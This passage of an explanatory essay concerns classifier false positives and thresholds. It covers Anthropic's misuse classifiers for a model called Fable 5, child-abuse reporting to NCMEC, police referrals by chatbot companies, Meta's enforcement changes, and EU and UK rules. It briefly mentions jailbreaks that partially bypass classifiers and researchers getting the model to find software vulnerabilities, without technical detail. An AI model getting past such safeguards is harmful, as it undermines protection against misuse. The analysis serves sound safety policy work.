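Anthropic defends the design partly by pointing to the size of the possible harm, which can justify many false positives under the cost rule. It also argues that refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months, including for people who never ask about biology.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the safety margin, which the cybersecurity classifiers have too, also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour. If the classifier's boundary lies far from the dangerous requests, an attacker who gets slightly past it reaches only material in the margin. Precision doesn't measure this benefit. A classifier with its boundary right at the edge of harm would have better precision on ordinary traffic, but a small bypass would expose something dangerous.

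What counts as a false positive is partly a matter of policy. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which the classifiers should always block
- high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), which they should also block until Anthropic can check who is asking
- low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, of which they block a large fraction to be safe
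- benign uses, such as debugging and analysing logs, which they should allow.

Anthropic calls blocks in the last group likely false positives. But a professional tester whose client has authorised the work would also consider a block wrong, even though the classifier did what Anthropic intended. Anyone who publishes an error rate should therefore state which harmless requests the policy is meant to block. Otherwise an operator could lower its false positive rate just by widening the policy to cover more of them.

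Anthropic tightened Fable 5's safeguards before later loosening them. On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on the model after Amazon researchers got it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic suspended access for everyone and trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The extra false positives therefore came with little added protection, since an attacker could have used another model, although the classifier did address the government's concern.

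In August Anthropic loosened the biology classifier by rewriting its rules and retraining it. Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 therefore isn't yet usable for professional biology research. To show why the boundary is hard to draw, the company cites captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom.

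Anthropic also promised some users about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the next version, Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The head of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If careful users switch to a model with weaker safeguards, some of the protection is lost.

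In June, Anthropic accepted more false positives to avoid holding a model back. By November it had chosen delay over a wider margin, and had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he argues that AI companies have to slow down enough to proceed safely. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. In it, Amodei doesn't specify whether the classifiers missed too much misuse, blocked too many harmless requests or both. The delay affects everyone waiting for the new models.

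### Reports of child abuse

Some flags create work for the police. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the reports to police around the world. NCMEC received about 20.5 million reports in 2024.

The share of reports that police find usable varies by country and definition. According to figures obtained by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Irish police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC in 2020 and confirmed that 852 (20%) contained abuse material. At least 471 (11%) were false positives. Germany's federal police found that about 48% of the roughly 206,000 reports they received in 2024 involved nothing criminal under German law. For the United States, *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn et al., 2024)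 gives estimates that 5% to 8% of reports lead to an arrest.

These percentages don't measure a classifier's precision. A report can contain real abuse material and still be useless because it doesn't identify a suspect, and an image that is illegal in one country can be legal in another. A lack of arrests can also mean that the police had too few investigators.

Companies have reason to report too much. The REPORT Act of 2024 raised the fine for a large provider's first knowing failure to report to as much as $850,000, and no comparable fine applies to mistaken reports. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than one million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon. Amazon had found the material while scanning AI training data, and it said it had used an over-inclusive threshold that produced many false positives. NCMEC could do little with the reports,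 mainly because they didn't show where the material came from.

The case for broad reporting is strong when one report can lead the police to a child who is being abused. A single image may expose an abuser with many victims, and investigators may connect it with evidence the company doesn't have. Missing that image could be far worse than making an officer look at dozens of harmless ones.

But this argument holds only if somebody looks at all the reports. Suppose a police unit receives 1,000 reports, half of them useful, and can investigate 500. If it can't tell in advance which are useful, it finds about 250 useful ones. The company then lowers its threshold, and the unit receives 4,000 reports, of which 700 are useful. The company's recall has improved, but the unit's 500 investigations now turn up only about 88 useful reports. If each report came with a calibrated score, officers could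 start with the most promising ones and would lose little or nothing. Grossman and colleagues found that officers often can't rank reports this way because many arrive with too little information.

In the United States, some courts have held that police need a warrant to open an automatically reported file if nobody at the company has looked at it. Human review before reporting therefore saves investigators time as well as removing mistakes.

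A mistake can have severe consequences for the person reported. In 2022, Kashmir Hill wrote in the New York Times about a San Francisco father who had photographed his young son's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's system flagged the pictures, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore the account, which held more than a decade of his email and photographs. The pictures did show a naked child, so a classifier given only the pictures had little chance of classifying them correctly.

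### Telling the police about a user

AI companies face a similar decision when a user appears to be planning violence. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its system sends such conversations to a small team of reviewers, and that it may contact the police if the reviewers find an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

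A strict standard for referring users to the police can miss a real threat, as it did before the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff considered contacting the police but decided the case didn't meet the standard of an imminent and credible threat. The company later widened its criteria for referrals.

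One known miss isn't enough to decide where to set the threshold. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were planning an attack, and classifiers and reviewers together referred 90% of them to the police, along with one in 10,000 of the other users. The police would receive 720 correct referrals and about 80,000 wrong ones. Each wrong referral could bring armed officers to an innocent person's door, and people who expect this may stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts they would never act on. But a correct referral might save several lives.

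A second source of evidence affects the trade-off between missed threats and wrong referrals more than a different threshold would. If the police can check a name against earlier reports, weapons seizures or threats made elsewhere, they can dismiss many wrong referrals without visiting anyone. A low threshold is then easier to defend for a private inquiry to a trained police contact than for a request that officers go to someone's home.

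### Meta's higher thresholds

In January 2025, having estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might be mistakes, Meta changed how it enforced its rules. It kept automated searches for serious violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For less serious violations, it would mostly wait until a user reported a post. It also began to require more confidence before its systems removed anything.

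Meta then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. That doesn't necessarily mean its decisions improved. If 15 of every 100 removals are wrong and the company removes half as much, mistakes halve while precision stays at 85%. Meta's later estimate that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook are correct is more informative, and is slightly better than the 80% to 90% implied by the January 2025 figure.

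In the first quarter after the change, however, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of Facebook views to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. An increase of 0.01 percentage points is 100,000 more views in every billion. The rate for violent and graphic content has more than doubled since then, for several reasons that the published figures don't separate.

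The first reports are consistent with the expected tradeoff of fewer wrongful removals for somewhat more harmful content. They can't show whether the tradeoff was worthwhile, because Meta changed some of its rules at the same time as its thresholds and has not published how many violating posts remain up. Applying the new thresholds to a random half of accounts would have separated their effect from that of other changes.

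### Legal duties on error rates

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy of their automated moderation and its possible rate of error. The largest platforms must break these down by EU language and undergo an independent audit every year. The law sets no maximum error rate and lets platforms report plain accuracy, which looks good whenever harmful content is rare.

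The Act also requires a platform to tell users why it restricted their content and whether it used automation. Users have at least six months to complain free of charge, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. A separate article requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety.

In Britain, Ofcom's codes of practice under the Online Safety Act address the threshold more directly. Services that scan for known child abuse images should strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall" and have people review a suitable proportion of the matches, giving priority to those more likely to be false positives. Larger services should also set targets for the accuracy and speed of moderation. Ofcom doesn't prescribe a number for precision or recall either, which is reasonable because the right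 balance depends so much on the harm, but a regulator needs to see both figures to judge the balance a service has chosen.

Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for services that host and share users' posts. It is less settled how far the rules apply to a private conversation with a chatbot, although a wrongful block there raises the same questions.

### Appeals, audits and published figures

Appeals help the people who make them, but they measure error poorly. Suppose 90 of 1,000 removals are wrong, and that half of the people with a valid complaint appeal, along with a fifth of the others. Then 227 people appeal and 45 of them should win. The success rate is about 20%, more than twice the true error rate of 9%, and half of the mistakes remain uncorrected. Appeals also don't measure missed harm, because the person who sent the harmful message has no reason to complain. The Google case shows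 that an appeal needs a reviewer who can consider evidence from outside the system and has the authority to overturn the decision.

The case for auditing unflagged traffic is the strongest, because only an audit can reveal what both the classifier and user reports miss. Audits are also practical. At two minutes each, 4,000 unflagged exchanges take 133 hours to read, or a little over two days for a team of ten. The prevalence effect is likely to be worst here, because an auditor might read thousands of exchanges before meeting a harmful one. If auditors miss 30% of the harmful exchanges, they will underestimate the harm that got through and overestimate the classifier's recall. An audit should therefore include seeded cases, and the operator should use the auditors' miss rate on those cases to correct the result.

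Published error rates help outsiders if they come from random samples and the company specifies the denominator for each rate. Reviewers and investigators can use precision to estimate how much of their work will be wasted, but a company can raise precision by flagging less. If it also publishes recall, with the uncertainty from the audit, outsiders can see when this happens. Neither figure shows how false positives are distributed among users, so the company should also publish counts per user. Where the company reports people to the police, the most useful figure is how many reports led to a confirmed case, and only the police can supply it. Without that feedback, a company can keep lowering its threshold and never learn that the police aren't reading the additional reports.
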